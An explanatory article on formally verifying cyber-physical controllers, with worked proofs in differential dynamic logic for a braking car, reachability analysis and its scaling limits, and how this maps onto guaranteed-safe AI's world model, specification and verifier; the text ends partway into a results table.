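# Verified Cyber-Physical Systems as a Template for Guaranteed-Safe AI

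## What are plant, controller and specification, and how do they map onto guaranteed-safe AI?

In a cyber-physical system, software controls a physical process. Examples include trains with automatic braking, airliners, infusion pumps and pacemakers. Mistakes in such software can kill people, so some engineers do more than test it. They write a mathematical model of the physical process and the software's decision rules, state in the same mathematics what must never happen, and prove that it never happens in the model. Computer scientists call this formal verification. They worked out its logic for ordinary programs in the 1960s and began extending it to programs that act on the physical world in the early 1990s.

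In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed the same arrangement for AI systems, especially highly autonomous and general ones, and called it guaranteed-safe AI. Most of the proposal's terms have older counterparts in engineering.

### A car and a barrier

Suppose a car is driving towards a barrier, and its onboard computer can brake or accelerate. The plant is the physical process being controlled, here the car's motion. Engineers also use "plant" for the equations that model this motion. The state is the set of numbers that describe the plant at one moment, here the car's speed and its distance from the barrier. The controller is the component that reads the state and chooses an action. The action changes how the plant moves, the controller reads the new state, and the loop repeats.

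The specification is the property that must hold, stated in the model's variables. Here it could be that the distance to the barrier never reaches zero. A specification covers only what its author wrote down. A parked car meets this one, so an engineer who also wants the car to arrive somewhere has to state and prove that as a separate property.

The computer makes its decisions at separate moments, while the car moves continuously in between. A model that includes both kinds of change is called a hybrid system. It needs both because a braking rule that looks sound on paper can fail if the computer next checks the distance a moment too late. The computer scientist André Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treats hybrid systems as the basis of all models of this sort. His standard teaching example is a bouncing ball, which involves no computer. The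 ball moves continuously through the air, and its velocity reverses instantly when it hits the ground. Every plant model involves decisions about what to leave out. A real ball squashes and springs back over a short but finite time, but Platzer deliberately omits this because it happens on a very different time scale from the flight and would make the model much harder to understand.

For the ball, the car and most of the systems that follow, engineers want to prove that from every permitted starting state, the system is in a safe state after any number of rounds of control and physical evolution.

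The engineer has to define "permitted" carefully. If the car starts two metres from the barrier at motorway speed, no controller can prevent a crash, so the engineer has to exclude that start. It is easy to exclude too little. Platzer points out that the claim "a ball let go at some height never rises above that height" is false as it stands, because someone may have thrown the ball upwards. The modeller has to add that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls down, and that the bounce does not give the ball extra speed. Trying to prove the claim reveals these missing conditions, which is one of the less advertised benefits of the method.

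"Any number of rounds" is meant literally. The theorem has no time limit, and the proof does not run the model forward for ten simulated hours and stop. (The trick is to find a condition that every round preserves, called a loop invariant.)

A test, by contrast, covers one run, with one starting state, one road surface and one sequence of decisions. Nathan Fulton and Platzer argue that autonomous systems have become too complex to make safe by testing alone, and that proof helps by ruling out large classes of bad behaviour at design time. A proof can cover so many cases partly because the modeller can deliberately leave details open. A modeller who does not know what the car in front will do can leave its behaviour open, and the proof then has to hold for everything that car might do within the model. The modeller can also leave the controller's choices open, stating the conditions under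 which it may accelerate or brake without fixing which it does. A single proof then covers every controller that stays within those conditions.

Testing also has an advantage over proof. A test covers a limited number of runs, but it uses a real car with real tyres, so its results include the effects of anything the engineers forgot to put in the equations. A proof can miss those effects because it covers infinitely many runs of a mathematical model of the car.

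### Proofs about software and proofs about motion

Engineers use "verified" both for proofs about a program alone and for proofs about a program together with the physics it acts on. Aviation, rail and medicine have examples of each.

The best-known proof about a program concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that governs access to a computer's hardware). *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, 2016) cites it as a complete kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. In such a proof, the machine that runs the program takes the place of the plant. Russell and his co-authors stress that this is convenient, because the correctness of ordinary software is defined relative to a fixed and known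 machine model, whereas a robot's designer knows its surroundings at best in part.

For the car, a software-only proof could show that the program commands the brakes whenever the distance in its memory falls below the threshold it has computed. This is useful because it rules out a class of bugs, but it doesn't show that the threshold is right for a wet road or that the car stops. A hybrid proof does show that the car stops, given the braking force that the model assumes.

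A proof about an ordinary program typically shows that if one condition holds before the program runs, another holds afterwards. Platzer's differential dynamic logic has statements of the same form, but about a hybrid system instead of a program.

A hybrid proof covers the car's motion, which a software proof does not, but on its own it doesn't cover the code. It usually treats the controller as a mathematical rule over exact real numbers, while the car's chip has only finite precision, so compilation and rounding can make the code behave differently from the rule. Platzer describes a tool called VeriPhy that closes this gap by generating machine code for a safety check around the controller and carrying the proof through several theorem provers.

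Russell and his co-authors also suggest a way to avoid modelling the plant, which is the real environment. They write that it may be practical to verify that a system acts correctly given the knowledge that it has. This is a weaker guarantee, because that knowledge can be wrong. If the car's sensors put the barrier at a hundred metres when it is forty metres away, a car that brakes correctly for a hundred metres meets this standard but still hits the barrier.

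### The mapping onto AI

Dalrymple and his colleagues define guaranteed-safe AI as a family of approaches that aim to produce AI systems with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Each approach has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. Because the guarantees are quantitative, they can bound the probability of failure when certainty cannot be proved.

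People in formal verification had been thinking along these lines for some time. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) divides the task of verifying AI into five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the formal specification, modelling the system, building computational engines to carry out the proofs, and designing systems that are correct by construction. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) describes the traditional verification problem as showing that a system M satisfies a property P, often with an explicit description of the environment E. When M is a control system, E can be the model that closes the loop, which is the plant in the car example.

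| Verified cyber-physical system | In the example of the car | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Equations for distance, speed and braking | World model |
| Safety property | The car never reaches the barrier | Safety specification |
| Theorem prover, or reachability tool (a program that computes every state the model can get into) | The software that checks the proof or computes where the car can end up | Verifier |
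| Controller | The rule that chooses between braking and accelerating | The AI system itself, which is not one of the three components |

The two columns differ most in the last row. The list of components omits the AI system because the guarantee is about that system. But an engineer who verifies the car has written the controller, or can at least read it, and the prover analyzes it line by line. A neural network is not written by a person as lines of code that can be read and analyzed in this way.

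A neural network can serve as the controller, at least in small cases. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) gives the example of a network steering a car in wind. The model consists of the state of the world, a noisy sensor that reports the car's position, and the network, which uses the current and previous readings to change the car's velocity. Time moves in discrete steps for simplicity, so the model has no differential equations. The proof about the whole car needs only one fact about the network, a bound on its output that holds for every input in a certain range. This bound doesn't involve the wind or the road, so a tool that only handles neural networks can check it.

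*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats verified neural controllers as a concrete precedent for stating safety guarantees over a network and a plant model together. The paper considers it problematic to extend this approach to an entire foundation model, a general-purpose network of the kind behind chatbots. Such models are very large, they behave randomly, and their inputs and outputs have no fixed meaning that a specification could refer to. The properties that matter for safety also tend to arise from the interaction of perception, planning and physical action, not inside the network. The paper instead proposes verifying how the surrounding system interprets and uses the model's outputs in safety-relevant decisions.

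The row for the plant hides a difference too. The car needs a couple of variables and some school physics. A general AI system affects people, markets and other software, and nobody has equations for those that compare with the equations of braking. (Dalrymple and his colleagues rank possible world models on a scale of levels.)

Training and verifying a controller on the same plant model is already a problem in ordinary control engineering. Developers typically train a neural controller by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) on a simulated plant. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) explains that training takes millions of operations, which would wear out a physical plant or take far too long, and that a half-trained controller can cause serious accidents. If engineers then verify the controller against the same plant model, an error in the model affects the controller's behaviour,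 and the proof will not reveal it. The paper deals with one such error, the difference between a simulation that moves in steps and a plant that moves continuously. It adds a margin to the set of states that the stepwise system can occupy and requires the enlarged set to stay clear of the forbidden states. This works because engineers can calculate the size of the margin, but they cannot do so for a factor that the model omits altogether.

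### What a proof about a model is worth

A proof can show that the controller in a model behaves safely, but not that the modeller built the right model. Platzer illustrates this with a joke about KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for his logic, which reads models from files. If someone renames bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and proves it, the proof succeeds, but no car is any safer.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the same distinction into definitions. An abstract guarantee is a property of the model, and someone can establish it by proof without touching a physical system. An operational guarantee is a statement about the real system in its real surroundings, and it must be falsifiable. Assumptions connect them:

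(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The model is m, the material that went into it before deployment, such as training data or calibration logs, is x, the real system is w, and the conditions it meets in operation are e. All four together are u. So if the model satisfies the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the assumption A is true of the model and reality as a pair, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee G.

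The formula is an implication, so when A is false the proof no longer supports G, but G may still be true, which people often miss. For example, Platzer proves that a bouncing ball is safe under the assumption, made for convenience, that it loses no speed when it bounces. Every real ball loses some, so a check of the model against a real ball would fail at the first bounce. Yet a real ball dropped from rest does stay below its starting height, because it bounces lower each time. Proving this for real balls requires a more general theorem that allows for lost speed.

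For the same reason, a verifier in guaranteed-safe AI at first produces only an abstract guarantee. The definition itself includes the phrase "relative to the world model". Getting from there to a safe AI system requires the assumption A, and A has to be something that could turn out false. Li and colleagues don't count statements like "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because no observation could ever violate them. One paper in their survey proves a vehicle or machine safe only if the sensors lose at most a stated number of measurements in any stretch of a given length, which an engineer can check against a log. "The world model is accurate enough" would not count either until someone specifies which quantities the model has to predict, how closely, and under what conditions.

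Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024 and found that they rarely stated their assumptions in a precise and testable form. The survey extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Of the labels given to the assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling, meaning how the author had simplified the system or how faithful the model was, and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, but many of the safety claims held only from particular starting regions. The survey covers research papers, which the three researchers selected from three subfields, so it is poor evidence about the paperwork behind a certified aircraft. It is better evidence about the literature from which guaranteed-safe AI borrows, particularly on neural networks. Explicit assumptions about the networks were rare even where networks were common, and most papers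 treated the network as one more mathematical function inside the model.

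## How is a controller proved safe against a plant model?

The example of the car and the barrier is small enough to prove by hand. Let x be the car's position on a straight road, v its speed, and m the position of the barrier. The car can accelerate at A or brake at b metres per second squared, and its computer chooses between the two at least once every ε seconds. The claim is that the car never passes m, however many choices the computer makes.

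Platzer (2012) gives this example in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, with a stoplight instead of a barrier. He states it in his differential dynamic logic (dL), which has a small programming language for describing how a system can behave and formulas for making claims about those descriptions. He calls the descriptions hybrid programs because they contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions.

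### The car as a hybrid program

```
car  ≡  ( ((?χ; a := A) ∪ a := −b);
          t := 0;
          {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )*
```

The top line is the controller. The symbol := gives a variable a new value at once, so a := A sets the acceleration to A, and a := −b applies the brakes. A semicolon means "and then". A question mark before a condition makes it a test. The run continues unchanged if the condition is true and is discarded if it is false. The condition here is called χ (the Greek letter chi), and the engineer still has to work out what it should be. The symbol ∪ means a free choice between the instructions on either side of it, so the car may always brake, and it may accelerate when χ is true. When both are allowed, the proof has to cover both.

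The last line is the plant. A prime marks a rate of change: position changes at the rate v, speed changes at the rate a, and t is a clock that the middle line has just reset to zero. The condition after the & sign must hold throughout the motion. Its first half, v ≥ 0, stops a braking car from rolling backwards. Its second half, t ≤ ε, ensures that the controller runs again within ε seconds. The motion may also stop earlier, so the model covers a controller that runs at irregular intervals, as long as none is longer than ε. Platzer remarks that systems without such a limit are rarely safe, because the motion could continue forever without the controller running again.

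The star at the end repeats everything inside the outer brackets any number of times, including none.

The model is physically unrealistic in at least one way. When a car has braked to a standstill too close to the barrier to accelerate, the equations don't allow time to pass, so the loop can only repeat in zero seconds. This doesn't undermine the claim that the car never passes m.

The claim itself is a dL formula:

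v² ≤ 2b(m − x) ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 → [car] x ≤ m

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". Square brackets around a program mean that what follows is true after every possible run. Because the motion may stop at any moment, a property that holds after every run holds at all times. Angle brackets, as in ⟨car⟩, mean that what follows is true after at least one run, and engineers use them to state that a car can reach some place. The property x ≤ m is slightly weaker than keeping the distance above zero, since it lets the car stop exactly at the barrier.

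The part before the arrow describes the permitted starts. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, so v² ≤ 2b(m − x) means the car has room to stop if it brakes immediately. Platzer gives a formula showing that this condition holds if and only if immediate braking keeps the car from passing m. The theorem therefore excludes only starts from which the car would crash whatever the controller did.

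### When may the car accelerate?

Once the computer has chosen to accelerate, it may not get another turn for ε seconds. So it should accelerate only if the car could do so for all of that time and still stop afterwards. In ε seconds of acceleration the car covers εv + Aε²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Stopping from there takes another (v + Aε)²/(2b) metres. The test has to be

x + (εv + Aε²/2) + (v + Aε)²/(2b) ≤ m

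Multiplying out the square turns the last term into v²/(2b) + (A/b)(εv + Aε²/2). The bracket εv + Aε²/2 now occurs twice, once on its own and once multiplied by A/b, and collecting the two gives

x + v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) ≤ m

This is χ. For a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², with a computer that decides every 0.1 seconds, the braking distance is 40 m and the remaining term adds 2.8 m. The car may therefore accelerate only if the barrier is at least 42.8 m away. The car covers about 2 m of the extra distance while accelerating, and it needs the other 0.8 m because it then brakes from 20.2 m/s instead of 20 m/s. If the computer decided only once a second, the car would need 69.4 m.

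Platzer also writes the test as a dL formula requiring that, after any permitted stretch of acceleration, braking keeps the car before m. dL allows such a formula inside a program, but the car's computer would then have to evaluate a claim about states the car has not reached. The arithmetic version needs only the current position and speed.

His survey prints the test with x − m where it should have m − x. The safety theorem still holds, because with the wrong sign and A > 0, the test fails everywhere in front of the barrier, so the car can only brake and doesn't pass m. A proof of safety alone would therefore not have revealed the misprint.

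### The invariant and its three proofs

The proof deals with the loop by induction, using a loop invariant. KeYmaera X takes a proposed invariant from the user and replaces the claim about the loop with three claims that contain no loop:

- The invariant holds in every permitted starting state.
- If the invariant holds before a round, it holds after the round.
- Wherever the invariant holds, the car has not passed m.

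The invariant has to exclude states where the car has not yet hit the barrier but can no longer stop in time. The safety property x ≤ m does not exclude them, so it cannot serve as the invariant. A car one metre from the barrier at 20 m/s satisfies x ≤ m, but even with the brakes on, it is nearly a metre past the barrier a tenth of a second later, so the round has not preserved the property. The condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x) excludes these states because it holds only when the car can still stop in time. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) uses an invariant of the same kind for an automated driving feature, in which a safety controller monitors the ordinary driving controller and brakes at 5 m/s² when the ordinary controller's request is no longer safe.

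Two of the three claims have one-line proofs. The invariant holds at the start because it is one of the starting assumptions. It implies safety because 2b(m − x) is at least v², which is never negative, and b is positive, so x can be at most m.

The remaining claim, that a round preserves the invariant, takes the most work to prove. dL has an axiom for each kind of instruction, and applying these axioms breaks the program into parts. A claim about a free choice becomes two claims, one for each option, and both must be proved. A test becomes an extra assumption, and an assignment becomes a substitution. A differential equation with a simple solution becomes a statement about that solution at every time t from 0 to ε.

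Suppose the car brakes. After t seconds its speed is v − bt and its position is x + vt − bt²/2. The invariant has to hold for these new values:

(v − bt)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vt + bt²/2)

When expanded, both sides contain −2bvt and b²t². These terms cancel, leaving v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which is the invariant before the round. Braking therefore preserves the invariant for any length of time, regardless of ε.

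If the car accelerates, its speed after t seconds is v + At and its position is x + vt + At²/2. The same substitution and some rearranging give

v² + (A + b)(At² + 2vt) ≤ 2b(m − x)

Multiplying both sides of the test χ by 2b gives this inequality with ε in place of t. Since t is at most ε, and neither v nor A is negative, the left side at time t is no larger than it is at time ε. So in this branch the inequality follows from the test alone, without the old invariant.

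The proof ends in statements about real numbers, with no programs or motion left in them. KeYmaera X settles these by quantifier elimination, which turns a formula containing "for all" or "there exists" into an equivalent one without them. For example, "there is a real number y with y² = z" becomes z ≥ 0. The accelerating case requires the inequality above to hold for all t between 0 and ε. Given that v and A are not negative and b is positive, eliminating t yields exactly the test χ, so an engineer could have found the test this way. Alfred Tarski showed in 1951 that such formulas, built from addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers, are always decidable, but the computation needed rises steeply enough to limit the size of the systems that engineers can verify.

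The proof never uses the numbers 20, 2, 5 or 0.1, so the theorem covers any combination of speed, barrier position, cycle time, brakes and engine that satisfies the stated conditions.

### What happens if the real brakes are weaker

Suppose the engineers put b = 5 into the car's software, but on the day the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet. The car is doing 20 m/s at 42.8 m from the barrier, so the test just passes and the controller accelerates for one cycle. The car is then 40.8 m away at 20.2 m/s, and the controller brakes from then on.

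If the car brakes at 5 m/s², it would stop exactly at the barrier. At 4 m/s² it needs 51.0 m to stop, 10.2 m more than it has, so it hits the barrier at about 9 m/s (32 km/h).

The proof is still correct. It also holds for b = 4, and a controller with that value in its test would not have accelerated with less than 53.0 m to go. The error is in the assumption that the real car slows by at least 5 m/s² whenever the controller brakes. The proof still guarantees safety in the model, but it no longer supports the claim that the real car is safe. The assumption can be checked by measuring the car's deceleration on a wet track.

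The invariant holds with no margin when braking begins and is false a tenth of a second later. A runtime monitor could detect the violation at that point, but the car can no longer stop in time, and it crashes about 2.8 seconds after braking starts.

A modeller can make the theorem more general without knowing the exact braking strength. If the program allows any acceleration at or below −b, instead of setting it to −b, the same invariant still holds and the theorem covers all brakes at least as strong as b. The theorem still needs a lower limit on braking strength, and a proof cannot supply one for a real road.

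Errors in a model's structure can be harder to see than a wrong number. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) gives a safety proof for a controller that brakes too late. The proof succeeds because the paper's deliberately flawed model discards the runs in which the obstacle stays put and the car can no longer stop.

### Equations without a usable solution

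The car's equations were easy because their solution is a polynomial in t. Many systems have solutions that involve sines and exponentials, which fall outside the arithmetic that Tarski's result covers, and others have no closed-form solution. Platzer calls the solution method hopeless for "serious" differential equations. The alternative is to use a differential invariant, a condition that the motion preserves and that can be proved without solving the equations.

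Daisuke Ishii has applied dL to a controller in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, introduces the logic with a particle that circles the origin and may drift inwards:

x′ = ux + y,  y′ = −x + uy,  with u ≤ 0

The particle starts at (1, 0), and the claim is that it never leaves the disc x² + y² ≤ 1. In each round the controller may pick a new value of u, as long as it isn't positive. The solution is a spiral made of sines, cosines and an exponential, but the proof uses only the rate of change of x² + y², which is 2xx′ + 2yy′. Substituting x′ = ux + y and y′ = −x + uy gives 2x(ux + y) + 2y(−x + uy), and the terms with xy cancel to leave 2u(x² + y²). This rate is never positive because u is never positive, so x² + y² starts at 1 and never increases, and the particle stays in the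 disc.

The general rule for proving that an inequality p ≤ q stays true is to show that it holds at the start and that the rate of change of p never exceeds that of q. This turns a question about whole trajectories into one about arithmetic at single points, which quantifier elimination can handle. The rule also explains why the terms cancelled in the braking case. While the car brakes, v² and 2b(m − x) both change at the rate −2bv, so the difference between them stays constant.

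As with loops, the property an engineer wants is often not an invariant, so the proof needs a stronger condition that is. Sometimes the proof takes several steps, each establishing a fact about the motion that the next step can assume. Platzer reports that he and Yong Kiam Tan showed that dL can prove every true invariant of a differential equation, and disprove every false one, as long as the invariant can be expressed in real arithmetic. Somebody still has to come up with the invariant. Mitsch and Platzer (2017), in *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE*, name loop invariants and differential invariants as the places where human insight matters most. They add that users often have to simplify the final arithmetic too, because a question that is decidable in principle may take far too long in practice. The work cannot be fully automated, because no algorithm can find a proof for every true claim about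 hybrid systems.

Modellers also change the plant model to make it easier to prove safe. Ishii's first model of the vehicle contains sines, cosines and a tangent, and he judged its properties difficult to prove in KeYmaera X. He therefore adapted an earlier model of a ground robot, which avoids the trigonometry by describing the road from the vehicle's point of view, with a target point moving towards the car along an arc. The new model also allows any curvature and acceleration within limits, instead of reproducing Autoware's control law. He proved safety for this simpler model, so the result applies to Autoware only to the extent that the model covers the software's behaviour.

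### KeYmaera X and the code it has to trust

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) lists six proofs about a car that has to keep clear of another car. The smallest took about 2,400 elementary steps and the largest about 25,700. All six together took 74 seconds of computer time, half of it for quantifier elimination. That doesn't include the hours someone spent looking for the invariants. No one will read 25,700 steps, so confidence in the result depends on the program that checked them.

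KeYmaera X confines the logical reasoning to a kernel of under 2,000 lines of code. The kernel contains the axioms of dL as plain formulas and a mechanism called uniform substitution, which replaces the letters in an axiom with concrete expressions. For instance, the axiom for tests is [?q]p ↔ (q → p), where the double arrow means "exactly when". To apply it to the car, the kernel replaces q with χ and p with the claim about the rest of the program.

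*Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (Mitsch, 2021) describes how the kernel represents an unfinished proof as an object containing the conclusion and a list of open subgoals. Only a handful of kernel operations can create or alter such an object. When the list is empty, the conclusion is a theorem. Researchers have also checked the rules of dL in the theorem provers Isabelle/HOL and Coq, although these checks don't cover the code that implements the rules.

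The prover's convenience features all sit outside the kernel. A tactic is a small program that decides which proof steps to try. A faulty tactic may get stuck or waste time, but it cannot produce a false theorem, because the kernel carries out every step. *ARCH-COMP25 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving* (Mitsch et al., 2025) includes a simple car model with its loop invariant noted in the file. One proof is the single word `auto`, and the other is a longer script that names each step. Both prove only that the speed never becomes negative, so the example does not show whether `auto` would suffice in harder cases.

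When auto stops before finishing a proof, either the model is wrong or the prover needs guidance from the user, and the screen looks much the same in both cases. KeYmaera X can distinguish these cases by searching for a counterexample, a set of numbers that satisfies all the assumptions of a subgoal but violates its conclusion. If someone tried x ≤ m as the car's invariant, a car one metre short of m and moving at 20 m/s would be a counterexample.

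By default, KeYmaera X's small kernel does not check arithmetic itself. The prover sends questions about real numbers to Mathematica, a large commercial program, or to the solver Z3, and the kernel accepts the answer. An error in either could put a false fact into an otherwise correct proof. If a formula makes only "for all" claims, the solver can instead supply a polynomial as evidence, which the prover checks for itself. Platzer writes that this always works in theory, but in practice only for problems of medium complexity. An older version of the prover could use arithmetic procedures that produced complete proofs, but these handled only problems with few variables.

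## How does reachability analysis work, and how large a system can be verified?

Finding a loop invariant takes insight. An engineer who has not found one can instead use reachability analysis to study which states the modelled system can enter. These states form the reachable set, and if it contains no unsafe state, the model is safe. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones.

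### Pushing a set forward

Suppose the car from the hand proof is 45 to 46 metres from the barrier, is moving at 19 to 20 m/s, and has just begun to brake at 5 m/s². On a graph of distance against speed, these starting states fill a small box. A reachability tool then works in rounds:

1. It moves the set forward by one short step. After 0.1 seconds the speed is between 18.5 and 19.5 m/s and the distance between 43.025 and 44.125 m.
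2. It encloses everything that happens during the step. Throughout the 0.1 seconds the car is between 43.025 and 46 m away.
3. It checks that this enclosure doesn't touch the unsafe set, here a distance of zero or less.
4. It starts again from the box at the end of the step.

After forty rounds every car in the original box has stopped, between 5 and 9.9 m from the barrier.

The boxes contain some states that no car reaches. After the first step, one corner represents a car 43.025 m away at 18.5 m/s, but a car that slow would still be at least 43.125 m away. These extra states don't affect the safety result here, because the corner that matters for safety (nearest and fastest) is reachable from a real starting state. In general, an over-approximation can cause a false alarm but cannot miss a collision in the model. When an enclosure touches the unsafe set, the enclosure alone isn't enough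 to determine whether the model can reach an unsafe state.

Checking a system only at the end of each time step can miss a violation. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018) uses the example of a point that circles the origin, turning 45 degrees per step. It starts at x = −5 with y between 0 and 1, and the line x = 4 is unsafe. In the paper, checks at the end of each step find a violation at the third step, from a start at y ≈ 0.66. But if the starts went only up to y = 0.5, x would lie between 3.54 and 3.89 at the third step and be exactly 5 at the fourth. Every check would pass, although every path crosses the line between those two steps. To avoid missing such crossings, a tool has to enlarge each computed set of states by a bound on how far the system can travel within a step.

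### Why enclosures grow

A harder case than the braking car is a square centred on the origin that rotates by 45 degrees per step, where we replace the result with an upright box around it each time. After one step the square's corners point along the axes, so the box has to be √2 times as wide as the square. The next step rotates the whole box, including the parts that no state reaches, so the new box is wider by another factor of √2. After eight steps the true set has made a full turn and is back where it started, while the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the original square.

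Smaller steps make this worse. With sixteen steps of 22.5 degrees, the box ends up about 72 times as wide, and the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps shrink further. All of this error comes from describing the set with upright boxes, and tool developers have reduced it by describing sets in other ways.

A zonotope is a centre plus a list of arrows, each of which may be scaled by any factor between −1 and 1. The square is a zonotope with two arrows, one along each axis. To rotate it, the tool rotates the arrows, and after eight steps it has exactly the original square. The tool can compute any linear step exactly in this way. If something outside the model's control, such as wind, pushes the system, each step also adds new arrows. Tools limit the list by replacing many short arrows with a few that cover them, which brings back a little of the old error each time. More precision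 therefore takes more computing time. In ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which developers run their tools on agreed problems, one problem is a line of three vehicles that may lose radio contact at any time (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The tool CORA needed 8 seconds to prove a spacing limit of 50 metres, with up to 400 arrows per state variable. For a limit of 42 metres it needed twice as many arrows, shorter steps and 25 seconds.

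A support function gives how far a set extends in a given direction. If only x ≥ 4 is unsafe, the tool needs only the set's extent in the x direction. For a rotated set, it can find this extent by rotating the direction back by the same angle and measuring the starting set in that direction, so no error builds up from step to step.

Nonlinear dynamics bend a set of states into curved shapes, which flat-sided zonotopes can only approximate. A Taylor model describes the bent set by a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus a small interval that covers the polynomial's error. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026), the competition's report on nonlinear systems, explains how the tool JuliaReach ensures that the interval is wide enough. The tool guesses an interval and applies the integral form of the differential equation to the resulting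 tube of paths. If the result lies inside the original tube, so do the true solutions. Otherwise, the tool widens the interval or shortens the time step and tries again.

CORA can instead replace the nonlinear equations at each step with linear ones and add an uncertain term to cover the difference. For smooth dynamics, that difference grows roughly with the square of the set's width, so a wide set gets more error, which widens it further. On one benchmark, a pair of coupled oscillators with five variables, the nonlinearity was so strong that CORA's developers had to split the starting set into 13 pieces. They also placed two artificial boundaries across the system's path to shrink the computed set, which would otherwise "explode in size".

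In a seven-variable model of enzyme reactions, the accuracy of the result depended heavily on the tool and the starting set. Geretti and colleagues report the width of the final enclosure for one variable. When the starting box was ten times as wide, JuliaReach's enclosure also became about ten times as wide, growing from 0.003 to 0.031. DynIbex's grew from 0.01 to 2.07, after half an hour of computing and with the starting box split into 64 pieces. Both enclosures contain the same true set, so at least 98% of the wider one's width is error.

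### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability has a more ambitious goal, which is to find the states from which the controller can still avoid disaster, whatever the disturbances do. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes the method. The engineer chooses a function that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. The value of a state is the lowest number this function reaches along the system's path from that state if the controller acts optimally.

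For the car, the function can be the distance to the barrier. The controller's best action is to brake at once, so the value of a state at distance d and speed v is d − v²/(2b), the distance left when the car stops. This value is zero or more exactly when v² ≤ 2bd, which is the loop invariant from the hand proof. The method therefore computes the invariant that a person would otherwise have to find.

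Few systems have such a simple formula for the value, so tools lay a grid over the state space and compute the value at each point, working backwards in time. They set it to the smaller of the function's value there now and the best value that the controller can secure from the next moment on. With 100 points per axis, the car needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 points. A system with six state variables needs 100⁶ = 10¹² points, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A quadcopter usually has twelve state variables (position, velocity, orientation and rates of turn), so it needs 10²⁴ points.

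Estimates of the practical limit changed little between 2015 and 2022. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put it at about five dimensions. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) treats anything above five as high-dimensional and notes that this limit rules out many robotics applications. Alla, Dower and Liu (2022), in *A Tree Structure Approach to Reachability Analysis*, give four as typical on a standard computer. DeepReach can handle larger systems because it trains a neural network to approximate the value function instead of computing it on a grid. But the network's error is unknown, so its output provides no guarantee until that error is bounded.

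### What no algorithm can do

Some of these difficulties would remain even with unlimited memory. Platzer cites results by Thomas Henzinger and others showing that, for very simple classes of hybrid systems, no algorithm can confirm every safe system as safe, and none can confirm every unsafe one as unsafe. The usual argument is that a continuous variable can hold any real number, so a model can store an unlimited count in it, for example the number n as 2⁻ⁿ. With a few switching rules, the model can then imitate any computer program. An algorithm that always decided whether the model reaches a given state would also decide whether any program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

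Particular hybrid systems may still be provable, but exploring all the states of a hybrid system may never finish, whereas for a finite machine it always does. Tools therefore have to approximate, and may stop without an answer.

Theorem provers are limited instead by the arithmetic left at the end of a proof. Quantifier elimination always gives an answer, but James Davenport and Joos Heintz proved in 1988 that its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) is 16 for n = 2, 65,536 for n = 4 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. Practical problems are often easier, but not always. Geretti and colleagues mention a predator-prey model with only two variables, for which KeYmaera X's solvers could not settle the arithmetic needed to show that the population cycle crosses a certain circle.

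### The sizes that tools handle

Bak and colleagues scaled reachability analysis to one billion state variables with a linear model of heat spreading through a block. Each variable is the temperature at one point of a three-dimensional mesh. For a linear system, a table of numbers called the matrix exponential gives the effect of every starting value on every later value. With a million variables, the table would take about 8 terabytes. Bak and colleagues compute only the rows for the quantities in the safety property and the columns for the quantities that are uncertain at the start. In 800 megabytes of memory, the full table fits for a system of at most 10,000 variables. The reduced table fits for a million variables, all of them uncertain, as long as the unsafe set involves fewer than 100 combinations of them.

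"Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions" describes its billion-variable result as an extreme case "with sufficient problem structure". The result is also weaker than a proof, because the method checks safety only at discrete time steps and uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Keeping guaranteed bounds on every number would have been infeasible at that scale.

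The latest competition results are more modest:

| Type of system | Largest benchmark solved in 2026 | Computing time | Reported by |
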